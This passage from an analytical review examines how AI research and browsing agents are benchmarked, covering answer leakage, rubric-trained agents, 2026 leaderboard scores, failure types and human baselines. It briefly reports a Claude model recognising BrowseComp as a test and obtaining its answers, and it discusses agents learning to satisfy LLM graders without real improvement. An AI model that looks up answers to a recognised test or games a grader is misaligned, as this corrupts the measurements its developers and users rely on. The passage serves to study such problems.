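**Fresh questions** protect against both leaked answers and facts that the model already knows. Without search tools, models scored near zero on *LiveBrowseComp*, which uses fresh questions, but models answered 20 to 44 percent of the questions on BrowseComp-Plus, which uses a fixed collection of pages. A fixed collection can leave out leaked pages, but it doesn't stop a model from answering from memory. However, fresh questions take a lot of work to write and have to be replaced as they go stale, so scores from different editions may not be comparable.

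Blocking pages works only for leaks that testers know about, and a specialised search tool may have leaks of its own. Valyu, a research agent that appears to favour curated sources, opened no leaked answers on the MedQA sample, but its leakage rate was 78 percent on PubMedQA, whose questions come from medical papers in the PubMed database.

**Inspecting trajectories** can catch leaks that the block list missed, but commercial agents often show only their final answer and the pages they visited. Automatic checks also miss some leaks. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues checked their answer detector against human labels on one dataset, it found 83 percent of the leaks.

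In March 2026 Anthropic reported that a Claude model had recognised BrowseComp as a test and obtained its answers. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the company's technical report on that model, shows how testers can correct a score after finding "unintended solutions". For a version with several cooperating agents, Anthropic flagged 11 such cases, updated its block list and reran those questions. Eight of the new answers were still correct, so the score fell by 0.24 points, from 86.81 to 86.57 percent. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered it by 0.87 points. Rerunning the questions was fairer because an agent that finds a leaked answer might have solved the question anyway.

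### Agents trained on rubrics

A newer problem can arise even if no benchmark question leaks, because developers now train research agents by rewarding them for meeting rubric criteria and then test them on benchmarks that grade reports in much the same way.

In *DeepRubric*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) built about 9,000 training tasks from Wikipedia and scientific papers. For each task, a model divided a broad topic into smaller questions and found documents that answered them. It wrote the research request and its rubric from the most specific questions. The team then trained an agent built on the small model Qwen3-8B to write reports, with an LLM judge scoring each rubric criterion from 0 to 4. The weighted rubric score made up half the reward, and format, citations and use of the search tool made up the rest.

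The researchers tested the agent on three benchmarks of long reports, including ResearchQA, which also grades answers with rubrics. The agent did about as well as the best earlier open agents, and its training took roughly a thirteenth of the computing time its closest rival needed.

That improvement could mean that the agent became better at research, or that it learned what LLM judges tend to reward, such as stating many separate facts in sentences that are easy to match to a criterion. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes rubric exploitation as overfitting to brittle criteria, which means learning the wording of a test instead of the quality it is supposed to measure. The results of *DeepRubric* don't show that this happened. The test tasks came from other sources, and the agent had to search online instead of using the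 local collection it had trained on. The risk is greater in the work of Mei and colleagues, who trained one version of their agent on what they call "benchmark-native" rubrics.

An agent can learn the style of grading from other tasks, so keeping the test questions secret would not solve this problem. Testers could have people compare the agent's reports from before and after the training, without telling them which is which. If the rubric scores rise but people see no improvement, the agent has probably learned to satisfy the grader. Developers should also say whether they trained an agent on rubrics, who or what wrote them, and whether the same model judged the reports in training and in the test.

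## What agents score now and why they fail

The best agents now answer more than 90 percent of BrowseComp questions correctly, but the best agent on LifeSearch earned only 63.4 percent of the available weight, and GPT-5.5 answered fewer than half of the Korean questions in K-BrowseComp. Some of this spread comes from how testers ran each benchmark. Much of the rest arises because agents find the right pages and then lose track of the question.

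### The newest scores

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports a BrowseComp score of 91.5 percent for that model, compared with 90.8 for Claude Opus 5, 90.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 87.4 for Claude Fable 5. Each figure is the model's best score at any level of reasoning effort. Steel.dev keeps a leaderboard of published results with the conditions each was obtained under, and R&D World (2026) and LLM Reference list more scores.

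| System | Score | Published | Tester and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5, several agents | 93.3% | June 2026 | Anthropic; 88.0% with one agent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, four agents | 92.2% | July 2026 | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | September 2026 | OpenAI |
| Kimi K3 | 91.2% | July 2026 | Moonshot AI; agent condensed its earlier steps |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.8% | July 2026 | Anthropic; up to 10 million tokens |
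| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4% | July 2026 | OpenAI |
| Ornith-1.5-397B | 86.6% | November 2026 | DeepReinforce |
| AREX-2 | 84.0% | September 2026 | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence |

In every row, the developer tested its own system, with its own tools and budget. AREX-2, a small model that anyone can download, came within half a point of GPT-5.5's score from five months earlier.

BrowseComp can no longer rank the top agents. With 1,266 questions, a score of 91 percent has a margin of error of about 1.6 points, so the four single agents between 90.4 and 91.5 percent are effectively tied. Errors in the answer key may also account for many of the remaining misses. An audit of BrowseComp-Plus found errors in 5 percent of the questions it sampled. If the full BrowseComp benchmark has a similar error rate, and the grader marks agents wrong on those questions, more than half of GPT-6 Astra's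 misses would be due to errors in the key.

Anthropic used a different search benchmark for its next major release, Claude Fable 5.2, which it announced on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The results table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports agentic search on WANDR, Perplexity's test of collecting hundreds of documented records. Fable 5.2 has a "relaxed score" of 82.1 percent, compared with 72.3 for Opus 5.5 and 68.7 for Fable 5.1. In July, Perplexity's own winning system had a soft F1 of 0.363. If the two measures are the same, the best result more than doubled in four months, but the tester and the harness also changed.

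Wang and colleagues ran 12 agents three times each on LifeSearch in August 2026, all with the same search service and page reader. LifeSearch gives partial credit, so its scores are not on the same scale as BrowseComp's, and the order of the models is more informative.

| Model | BrowseComp | LifeSearch | K-BrowseComp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 91.2% | 45.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.8% | 56.1% | – |
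| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4% | 63.4% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.4% | – | 45.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.3% | 41.9% | – |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 83.4% | 46.9% | 30.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 79.3% | – | 30.7% |

Kimi K3, Opus 5 and Sol score about the same on BrowseComp, but on LifeSearch their order reverses and their scores span nearly 18 points. One likely reason is persistence, as Sol averaged 86 steps per LifeSearch task, compared with 39 for Opus 5 and 19 for Kimi K3. Across the 12 agents, step count and score had a rank correlation of 0.76. This doesn't prove that extra steps raise scores, since better models may also keep working longer.

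Sol's reports were also the longest, at nearly 24,000 characters, about twice the length of Opus 5's. LifeSearch never deducts points, so a longer report has more chances to meet a criterion and little risk of lowering its score. But Hy4 Preview, made by Tencent, where Wang and colleagues work, came third with reports of under 10,000 characters, so length alone doesn't explain the rankings. Even Sol averaged below 50 percent on 41 of the 203 tasks.

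### How much of the Korean drop comes from Korean

GPT-5.5 scored about 39 points lower on K-BrowseComp than on BrowseComp, but this doesn't establish that the model is weak on Korean material, because difficulty and budget changed along with the language. OpenAI ran the BrowseComp test with its own tools and a very high reasoning setting, while Lee and colleagues allowed ten searches per Korean question, through one search service.

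OpenRouter's *BrowseComp* shows how much the search budget can matter when the questions stay in English. In August 2026, OpenRouter tested each model with different search engines and different limits on the number of turns in which it could search. The models saw only excerpts from search results, not full pages.

| Model and search engine | 1 turn | 5 turns | 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Perplexity | 35.8% | 66.5% | 89.0% |
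| Claude Opus 5, Exa | 29.4% | 52.5% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Perplexity | 46.3% | 65.2% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Exa | 46.7% | 60.1% | 77.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, Parallel | 20.0% | 35.2% | 69.1% |

With Perplexity's engine, cutting the turn limit from 25 to five lowered Sol's score by 17 points and Opus 5's by more than 22, and halved DeepSeek V4 Flash's. The ranking also changed with the limit, as Sol led Opus 5 by 10.5 points with one turn but trailed it by 6.6 with 25.

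With five turns, Sol and Opus 5 each scored about 25 points below their best published results. If the ten-search limit and the simpler harness lowered GPT-5.5's score on the Korean test by the same amount, they would account for about 25 of the 39 points, and language, subject and difficulty would account for the other 14. The true split could be quite different, because GPT-5.5 was not in OpenRouter's test and a single turn can include several searches.

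The limit of ten searches per run seems to have held the agents back. On the Korean questions, GPT-5.5 averaged 7.1 searches when it was right and 9.2 when it was wrong. DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 9.8 when it was wrong. Given the limit, these averages mean that about 80 percent or more of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's wrong runs used all ten searches, as did at least a fifth of GPT-5.5's. More searches might have produced correct answers in some of these runs, though hard questions use up searches whether or not the agent would eventually solve them.

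Lee and colleagues tested the effect of the search budget on 100 questions, but only with two much weaker models. Doubling the limit from ten searches to 20 changed Gemma-4-31B's score from 29 to 28 percent and the Korean model K-EXAONE's from 12 to 16, differences small enough to be chance. Switching from Perplexity's search engine to Exa, with the limit at ten, lowered Gemma's score to 17 percent and raised K-EXAONE's to 15. They conclude that neither the amount of searching nor the engine predicts success well. OpenRouter's results make this doubtful for stronger models, though it may be true of these two.

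Some evidence also suggests that the questions are hard for reasons other than language. Native speakers solved very few of the human-written ones in half an hour. All the questions were in Korean, but GPT-5.5 got 51 percent of those on entertainment right and 25 percent of those on science, computing and academia (a group of only 20 questions). Models built by Korean companies did no better, with a best score of 10.33 percent, but they are weaker systems in general, so their scores provide little evidence about the effect of language.

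Testers could separate the causes by running BrowseComp in Lee and colleagues' harness with a limit of ten searches, running the Korean questions with a generous limit, and translating a sample of each set into the other language. Until someone does this, the 39-point drop is not a reliable measure of how well GPT-5.5 handles Korean.

### Nine ways for a search to fail

A score doesn't show where an agent went wrong, so Lee and colleagues read trajectories by hand and sorted the failures into nine types. The examples come from their runs.

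| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | The run breaks off or ends without a valid answer | The Korean model Kanana-2 kept sending malformed search requests |
| F1 | The first searches lead nowhere | Broad queries about racehorses turned up no candidates |
| F2 | The agent can't get at the evidence | The question required sorting a YouTube channel's videos from oldest to newest |
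| F3 | The agent fails to connect sources | It found evidence at two universities but lost the person who linked them |
| F4 | The agent misreads a table, list or record | It gave the size of a neighbouring file, 1.56 MB, instead of 698.85 kB |
| F5 | The agent picks the wrong result | It found evidence about the right station, then followed the wrong mountain |
| F6 | The agent confuses rare names or spellings | It settled on another person in the right academic field |
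| F7 | The agent loses track of a constraint | It named the pop group Winner, which fails the condition on albums |
| F8 | The agent miscounts, misorders or miscalculates | It found the right numbers but counted their divisors wrongly |

To classify a failure, a tester can use the checklist of intermediate values that comes with each K-BrowseComp question. The tester reads the trajectory from the beginning and marks the first value the agent missed or got wrong, because later mistakes often follow from that one. In the question about the thirteenth poem in Lee Su-ik's tenth collection, an agent that never identified the poem discussed in the exam probably searched badly at the start (F1). An agent that opened the right book but returned the twelfth title misread the contents page (F4).

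Many failures fit more than one type. The 100 machine-written questions have 135 labels in total, 59 of them for misread tables and records. These counts don't show how common each failure is in general, because the questions were designed to provoke particular mistakes. Lee and colleagues read the trajectories and judged F0, F3, F5 and F7 to be the main problems once an agent has found relevant evidence.

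### One error from first search to final answer

One of the machine-written questions describes a right-handed pitcher for the Kiwoom Heroes who led the Korean baseball league in earned run average, strikeouts and innings pitched in 2022. It asks for the date of the 2026 game in which opposing batters had their highest average against him.

1. The agent searched for the 2022 pitching records and correctly identified An Woo-jin.
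2. It searched for his 2026 appearances and reached the right record pages, along with reports on individual games.
3. At this point it needed a list of every game, with the date and the opponents' average. It never made one. It picked a game that looked plausible from the pages it had already found.
4. It answered 14 May. The correct date was 8 May.

The agent went wrong at the third step. A tester who saw only the final answer might have guessed that the agent had the wrong pitcher or had not found the records. A harness that made the agent list all the games before choosing might have helped. More searching might not have helped, because the agent had already reached the right pages.

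Lee and colleagues class this as constraint tracking (F7) because the agent never checked that its game had the highest average. A tester could also argue for F8, which covers comparisons. The choice affects what a developer would try to fix, so it would help to have two people label the same trajectories and report how often they agree.

The wrong answer about the pop group shows the same weakness on a question with several constraints. The question set conditions on a competition before the group's debut, the members' nationalities and the group's albums, and only Ladies' Code met all of them. The agent searched for each clue separately and applied the results to different groups, instead of keeping one list of candidates and crossing out those that failed.

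In another case the agent committed to an answer too early. It was supposed to identify a television drama and then find a line in one of its songs. Instead it started from the songs, settled on the drama *My Lawyer, Mr. Jo*, and then searched only for material about that drama. The song it returned, "Trapped Heart", is from the drama's soundtrack, so checking only the last step would not have revealed the mistake.

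Models are often confident in such answers. Lee and colleagues measured this with expected calibration error. They grouped the answers into five bands by the model's stated confidence and compared the average confidence in each band with the share of answers that were right:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{5} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in band $b$ and $n$ is the total. GPT-5.5's error was about 32 points. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite was right only 11 percent of the time and had an error of 57 points, which is possible only if it was very sure of many wrong answers.

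### Instructions that agents did not follow

Wang and colleagues found three recurring failures in LifeSearch. Some agents asked the user a question instead of doing the research, some used evidence from the wrong period, and many left out details that the request required. These failures occurred even though the prompt instructed every agent never to ask for human help, to treat the user's date as a hard cutoff, and to list every explicit requirement in the request before finishing.

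GPT-5.6 Sol and Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro both asked needless questions in some runs, and those runs ended without a report. Sol had the highest score, so it can't have had many of them.

Agents' use of data from the wrong period was most noticeable in Hy4 Preview, but the effect is easiest to measure in DeepSeek-V4 Pro's profile of a GitHub project, which used figures from a month after the cutoff. The rubric listed 99,065 stars (the number of users who had bookmarked the project), and the agent reported 103,146. This 4 percent difference would hardly matter to a user who wanted a general idea of the project's popularity, but using a stock price or case count from a month later could change the conclusion.

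The omissions can be very small. On the Dify task, Hy4 Preview correctly reported that a workflow can start from a user's input or from an automatic trigger, but it failed the criterion because it didn't add that one workflow can't use both. Someone planning a system would want to know that, but couldn't tell from a fluent summary that it was missing. With about 20 criteria per task, omissions like this probably account for more failed criteria than the other two kinds of failure combined, though Wang and colleagues don't give a count for each.

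OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Astra asks questions when the answer could change the outcome and, if nobody replies, proceeds on sensible assumptions where appropriate. OpenAI also acknowledges that earlier models could lose track of the original request or its constraints when a user added instructions partway through. In the company's coding tool, Astra can keep notes during long sessions and search its earlier work for requirements, which might also help it keep track of constraints. These are OpenAI's own descriptions, and Astra came out after the LifeSearch runs, so they don't show whether it would make fewer of the same mistakes on LifeSearch.

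### Searches that agents never made

The failures described so far mostly happened after an agent had found something useful. Java and colleagues looked at the searches that agents left out. Their benchmark, LiveDRBench, has eight kinds of task, such as finding every paper that uses a given combination of datasets or identifying a flight incident from a description. For each task, they worked out the necessary queries, the smallest set of searches that would uncover all the requested information, and checked how many of them each agent had covered.

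| Agent | Necessary queries covered | Searches that built on earlier ones | Independent searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 66.0% | 34 | 64 |
| DeepResearcher (open source) | 53.4% | 5 | 5 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 52.0% | 15 | 25 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 46.8% | 39 | 24 |

On average the four agents covered about 55 percent of what they needed. Java and colleagues conclude that agents don't search broadly enough, and the agent that made the most independent searches came first, with an F1 of 0.55. But the number of searches explains only part of the results. DeepResearcher made about ten and covered more of the necessary ones than Gemini's agent did with about 63. Many of Gemini's searches must have been repetitive or irrelevant to the task. But DeepResearcher's F1 was well below the best agent's, so making the right searches doesn't guarantee that an agent will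 use what it finds.

These agents are from an earlier generation. Wizwand's *Web Browsing and Navigation on BrowseComp* lists OpenAI's agent at 51.5 percent in November 2025, 40 points below GPT-6 Astra, so the 55 percent figure should not be quoted as a fact about current agents. The evidence on whether newer agents still search too little is only indirect. In OpenRouter's runs, models from mid-2026 improved a lot with a larger budget, so they can use extra searches well when they get them. On LifeSearch, where each agent decided when to stop, GLM-5.2 averaged only 11 steps per task and came second to last.

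The K-BrowseComp failures are more recent and come from models available in spring 2026, and the LifeSearch failures date from August. Agents lost track of requirements in both, and in LifeSearch this happened even to agents that score around 90 percent on BrowseComp. A BrowseComp question has one short answer, so an agent that forgets a clue can still recover if the last page it opens happens to match. In a report with 20 requirements, each one the agent forgets lowers its score.

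## Comparing agents with people on the same search tasks

An agent's score alone does not show whether a person would have done better, because people who search by hand also forget requirements, copy figures wrongly and run out of time. Some researchers have therefore given their search tasks to people as well. In five such tests, people fully completed between 0 and 54 percent of the tasks, and they did better than the agents in some tests and worse in others. Much of the variation in these results comes from how long people had and how the researchers chose the tasks.

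### Choices in a human baseline

Three of the five tests used benchmarks described earlier (Mind2Web 2, WideSearch and K-BrowseComp). In the fourth, *VeriWeb* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave people 12 minutes for each of 50 multi-part research tasks. In the fifth and newest, *HyperBrowseComp* (Aji, Ramadhan and colleagues, October 2026) had native speakers answer questions in Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese.

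| Benchmark | People | Tasks | Time allowed | AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web 2 | 7 | 30, three people each | Could stop after 60 minutes | Banned |
| WideSearch | 10 | 20, one person each | Unlimited | Allowed |
| VeriWeb | 5 | 50 | 12 minutes | Not stated |
| K-BrowseComp | 4 | 60, one person each | 30 minutes | Banned |
| HyperBrowseComp | Not stated | 30, one attempt each | Could stop after 60 minutes | Banned |

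The first choice in designing a comparison is who takes part. *Mind2Web 2* admitted only people who did well on two practice tasks, which probably raised the human score. *VeriWeb* required a bachelor's degree, and the Korean and Southeast Asian tests required native speakers. None of the five studies describes its participants as professional researchers.

Pay affects how hard people try. *VeriWeb* paid a generous flat fee of $20 for each 12-minute attempt, so a careless answer earned as much as a right one. The DeepFact study of expert fact-checkers handled this better by making full pay depend on how well they did on hidden test claims.

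With a time limit, people who would have found the answer later are counted as failing, and it's hard to say what an equal limit for an agent would be. K-BrowseComp gave people 30 minutes and GPT-5.5 ten searches. When AI tools are banned, the human score measures unaided searching. WideSearch allowed them, which is closer to how people work now, but its human score may include some of an assistant's work.

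Testers also have to compare people and agents on the same number of attempts. One person's answer corresponds to one run of an agent, and the best of three people to the best of three runs. In a separate study of effort, Wong and colleagues had two annotators complete each of 100 WideSearch tasks and kept only the data from the more accurate one. This is a sensible way to measure the effort a good answer takes, which averaged 2.33 hours and 44 web pages, but keeping the better of two attempts would inflate a human score.

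Finally, people and agents should get the same tasks, so that testers can compare their results task by task.

### Seven people and 30 tasks

The 30 tasks in the Mind2Web 2 study were chosen at random. Each task went to three people who had never seen it before. They searched in an ordinary browser and, like the agents, had to link every fact to a web page. They could give up after 30 minutes if they saw no way to solve the task. On average they spent 18 minutes and opened 110 pages per task, and the most laborious task took 375 pages. *Mind2Web 2* notes that these figures understate the work, since some participants skipped steps or stopped early.

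| | Partial score | Full success | At least one success in three | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.83 | 18.4 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 8.4 |
| Grok DeeperSearch | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 5.7 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 7.4 |
| OpenAI Operator | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 9.7 |

The researchers summed this up by saying that OpenAI's research agent achieved 50–70 percent of human performance in half the time. The range comes from dividing the agent's full success, partial score and time by the people's:

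$$\frac{0.28}{0.54} \approx 0.52, \qquad \frac{0.54}{0.79} \approx 0.68, \qquad \frac{8.4}{18.4} \approx 0.46.$$

The agent did about half as well as people if only complete answers count, and about two thirds as well if partial answers also count. For the share of tasks solved at least once in three attempts, the ratio is 0.48, just below the quoted range.

In these ratios, the human and agent scores come from different sets of tasks. People attempted 30 tasks from the private test set, while the agents' scores are averages over all 120. The researchers therefore already had the agents' results on those 30 tasks and could have published them too.

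The ratio is also uncertain because the 54 percent human success rate comes from 90 attempts, three on each task. Its margin of error would be about 10 points if all the attempts were independent, and about 18 if the three people on each task always succeeded or failed together. The actual margin is somewhere between the two. People are clearly ahead even with the wider margin, but a true human rate anywhere from 36 to 72 percent would put the agent at between 39 and 78 percent of human performance.

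OpenAI's agent tended to fail the same tasks on every run, whereas one person could often solve a task that another had failed. This difference appears in the column for three attempts but not in the averages. If every task were equally hard, a 54 percent success rate would give people at least one success in three attempts on $1-0.46^3$, or 90 percent, of tasks. They achieved 83 percent. The same calculation gives 63 percent for the agent, but it achieved only 40 percent. The difference may be partly because the three human attempts came from different people, while the three runs came from one system.

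The time saving also needs careful interpretation. A user can do something else during the eight minutes an agent takes, but then has to check the answer. The agent's answers averaged 559 words, compared with 186 for the people's answers.

All the agents' answers date from April to June 2025, so the 50–70 percent figure describes the products available then. Agents' scores on BrowseComp have risen steeply since. A new comparison on Mind2Web 2 would also need new human attempts, because prices and other answers on the live web have changed.

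### People slip and agents invent

*Mind2Web 2* also compares the errors that people and agents make. Annotators labelled the errors in one answer per task from the people and one from each of five systems.

Agents often left out something the task asked for or invented a web address, but none of the people's answers had either error. When asked about Nobel Prize winners from 2004 to 2024, ChatGPT Search stopped at 2014. Operator made up three links that looked like Federal Reserve and Reuters pages. In another task, it opened the right page but reported an address that was off by a few words.

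People's most common error was breaking one of the task's conditions. One participant, asked to find two datasets from American universities, included one from a lab at the University of Waterloo in Canada. OpenAI's research agent made fewer errors of this kind than people did. In a task about news articles with several fine-grained conditions, every human participant overlooked something, while most of the agents did better. Operator did not make fewer of these errors than people. When asked for a shopping list costing $200 to $600, it once gave one that cost $1,277.97.

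People also made copying errors. One correctly identified the architect Liu Jiakun as the latest Pritzker Prize winner but wrote the surname as "Lia". Few readers would be misled by that for long. An invented source is worse, because the reader has to open the link to discover the problem. OpenAI's research agent gave a faulty link or a claim that its source did not support in 23 percent of the 30 tasks (about seven), and each of the other four systems did so in at least half.

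The labels may contain errors, because one of the labellers was the evaluator whose mistakes caused most of the disagreements in the audit of the automatic grader.

### One person or a checked team

A second person can catch mistakes caused by inattention relatively easily, which may explain why Wong and colleagues report two very different human scores for WideSearch's large tables.

In a test of people searching alone, ten people completed two tables each, with no time limit. Four of the 20 tables (20 percent) were entirely correct. The best agent system of 2025 scored 5.1 percent on the same measure over all 200 tasks. In percentage points, people had a larger lead on partial credit. Their F1 was 69.2 percent for rows and 82.4 percent for cells, while the best agent scores were 38.5 and 62.2 percent.

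The paper's abstract adds that several people who check one another's work can get nearly 100 percent right, given enough time. A short calculation shows how both figures could be true. Suppose two people each fill a 100-cell table with 99 percent accuracy and make their mistakes independently. Each alone has a 37 percent chance of a perfect table. If they compare tables and correct every cell on which they differ, errors remain only where both were wrong, in at most one cell in 10,000. Their chance of a perfect table rises to $0.9999^{100}$, or 99 percent. In practice, two people may trust the same bad page or miss the same row, so the gain would be smaller.

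However, the paper describes no separate trial in which teams attempted the tasks and a grader scored them. The gold tables come from repeated searching and cross-checking, so a careful team would score near 100 percent almost by definition. The figure shows that the tasks are feasible, but not how often a new team would succeed.

On cell F1, agents have since caught up with people searching alone. In OpenRouter's August 2026 test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 84.0 percent, slightly above the people's 82.4 percent. The human score comes from only 20 tables, so the result is best read as a tie.

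### Twelve minutes against two hours

*VeriWeb* comes closest to comparing the two kinds of human standard directly. An annotator searched for one to two hours to write each gold answer and received $50. Two teams of two reviewers then checked the work separately, the annotator revised it, and another reviewer made a final check. The reviewers shared a $20 bonus, of which 80 percent went to the team with the more useful comments.

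Five other people then had 12 minutes per task, roughly what the deep-research agents needed, and nobody checked their work. They completed none of the 50 tasks in full. The table gives the average share of each answer that was correct at each of five difficulty levels, with ten tasks per level. The last column is the unweighted average of the five levels.

| | Time per task | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Average |
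|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12 min limit | 47% | 40% | 15% | 6% | 1% | 21.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, deep research | about 12 min | 93% | 47% | 24% | 1% | 0% | 33.0% |
| OpenAI o3, deep research | about 12 min | 75% | 63% | 8% | 7% | 0% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5 with a search tool | about 4 min | 80% | 58% | 0% | 6% | 0% | 28.8% |
| OpenAI o3, several agents | about 40 min | 69% | 62% | 6% | 4% | 0% | 28.2% |
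| GPT-4o in a browser | about 10 min | 18% | 15% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 7.0% |

Nine of the 20 agent set-ups had a higher average than the people. The agents' lead is largest at Level 1, but the researchers assigned tasks to that level because at least one agent had completed them. Level 5 contains the tasks on which agents had made essentially no progress. The levels are therefore partly based on the agents' results, and levels based on people's results could give a different pattern.

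*VeriWeb* assumes that people with enough time would score close to 100 percent, because people wrote the gold answers. This assumption has the same weakness as the WideSearch claim, and the answers are not flawless. In one published example, an intermediate answer gives 1906 as the year the *Lusitania* sank, but the ship was launched that year and sank in 1915. The mistake doesn't affect the final answer, which is an older wreck, but several reviewers missed it.

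### Half an hour or longer for one hidden fact

People did worst relative to an agent in the K-BrowseComp trial, where each question asked for a single fact. Lee and colleagues sampled 30 human-written and 30 machine-written questions, had native Korean speakers attempt each one once, and compared the results with GPT-5.5's existing answers to the same questions.

| | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
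|---|---|---|---|
| People | 9 (15.00%) | 7 | 44 |
| GPT-5.5 | 26 (43.33%) | 24 | 10 |

People spent 22 hours searching on the 44 questions they left unanswered. Of the 16 answers they gave, 9 were right (56 percent), compared with 26 of GPT-5.5's 50 answers (52 percent). If wrong answers scored minus one instead of zero, both would score 2. The model's advantage in this trial was that it answered far more often, with about the same reliability as people.

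On the human-written questions, people solved one of 30 and GPT-5.5 solved 15. On the machine-written questions, people solved eight of 30 and GPT-5.5 solved 11. The smaller gap makes sense because two other models had already failed to solve each machine-written question, while nobody had selected these questions for being hard for people.

Aji and colleagues set a looser limit for HyperBrowseComp, whose questions were also meant to be extremely hard. Many of the answers are in videos, scanned books or maps. One German question describes a moment in a YouTuber's video of a truck-driving game. The solver has to find the real street that the game copies, notice a bank there, and look up a figure in the bank's pay report for 2010.

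People were allowed to give up on a question after an hour. They gave up on four of the 30 questions, and the average attempt took 89.5 minutes. The table compares them with Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best of the five models tested.

| Language | People correct | Gemini 3.7 Flash correct | People's average time | People's median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 40 min | 35 min |
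| Thai | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 160 min | 60 min |
| Vietnamese | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 69 min | 58 min |
| All | 15 of 30 | 13 of 30 | 90 min | 55 min |

Only eight questions were solved by both people and Gemini. People alone solved another seven and Gemini alone another five, so always picking the correct answer when only one was right would have given 20 right answers. Gemini averaged about 18 minutes per question over the full benchmark, a fifth of the time people took on this sample.

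People were right on 15 of the 26 questions they answered (58 percent), almost the same share as in the Korean trial. They left far fewer questions unanswered. The extra time is a likely reason, but the questions and participants also differed.

For BrowseComp itself, Lee and colleagues say only that people with a web browser cannot solve its questions within two hours. This is a useful description of difficulty, but it isn't an accuracy figure, so it shouldn't be compared with the agents' 90 percent.

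### Why people win some tests and lose others

People who write gold answers are held to a different standard from people who attempt the tasks under a time limit. Someone writing a gold answer can spend hours on it and, if the question was constructed backward, starts with the answer. The result shows that the task has a solution. An agent can't outscore the writer, because the writer's own answer is the key, and the agent may lose points for a correct finding that the writer missed. Someone with 12 or 30 minutes has to work out how to find the answer from the request alone, and an incomplete search counts as a failure.

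This explains how VeriWeb can report human scores of both nearly 100 percent and zero, so "human level" on that benchmark could mean either. A company deciding whether to replace a two-hour search with an agent needs the score people get when they aren't rushed, while a user who would give up after ten minutes needs the timed score.

The kind of task also affects the comparison. Most Mind2Web 2 tasks are tedious but easy to plan, so people who persist usually complete most of the work. A K-BrowseComp question may have no obvious first search. An agent can try many dead ends quickly, while a person can spend the whole half hour on a few.

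How researchers select the questions can also favour one side. Before the HyperBrowseComp trial, Aji and colleagues used Gemini 3.7 Flash and other models to find and remove 77 questions that models could answer from memory. This put models at a disadvantage, though real users would have benefited from those answers. LiveBrowseComp put people at a disadvantage by removing the questions they solved quickly.

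Testers could avoid much of the argument over time limits by recording when each person finishes and reporting the share of tasks solved after 10, 30, 60 and 120 minutes. Completion times are also a useful measure of difficulty. For *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (Alazraki, Shen and colleagues, 2026), three experts timed themselves on 753 search and coding tasks that took from a few seconds to an hour. Their times agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The smallest of four agents was 87 percent as accurate as the largest on search tasks that took people six seconds or less, but only 25 percent as accurate on those that took more than 12.5 minutes.

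Measuring how long people take works only when they finish. In the Korean trial, 44 of the 60 questions have no completion time, and leaving them out would make the benchmark look much quicker to complete than it is. Testers should record these questions as taking "more than 30 minutes".

### What 30 questions can show

With 30 questions and a score near 50 percent, the margin of error is about 18 points either way. The usual formula for the margin fails for scores near zero. For one correct answer out of 30, it gives a range that starts below zero. The Wilson interval avoids this. If $\hat p$ is the observed score, $n$ is the number of questions and $z = 1.96$, the 95 percent range is

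$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

| Questions | Who answered | Correct out of 30 | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-BrowseComp, human-written | People | 1 | 1–17% |
| K-BrowseComp, human-written | GPT-5.5 | 15 | 33–67% |
| K-BrowseComp, machine-written | People | 8 | 14–44% |
| K-BrowseComp, machine-written | GPT-5.5 | 11 | 22–54% |
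| HyperBrowseComp | People | 15 | 33–67% |
| HyperBrowseComp | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 | 27–61% |

Only the gap on the human-written Korean questions is too large to be explained by chance. For HyperBrowseComp, the formula for comparing two agents on the same questions also works for comparing people with an agent. People solved seven questions that Gemini missed, and Gemini solved five that people missed, so people lead by 6.7 points, with a margin of error of 22.5 points. People could therefore be far better than Gemini or clearly worse. Each language has ten questions, so the margin on either score alone is around 30 points for a single language.

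These ranges also don't account for differences between searchers. Four people shared the 60 Korean questions, so one slow searcher could have affected about 15 of them. On the Thai questions, the average time was 160 minutes but the median was 60, so a few very long searches must have pulled up the average. Giving the same few people more questions would not solve this problem.

If people and Gemini kept disagreeing at the same rate, it would take about 340 questions just to shrink the margin of error to the size of the 6.7-point gap. At 89.5 minutes per question, that is roughly 510 hours of searching.

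## Comparing agents' reports with the work of experts

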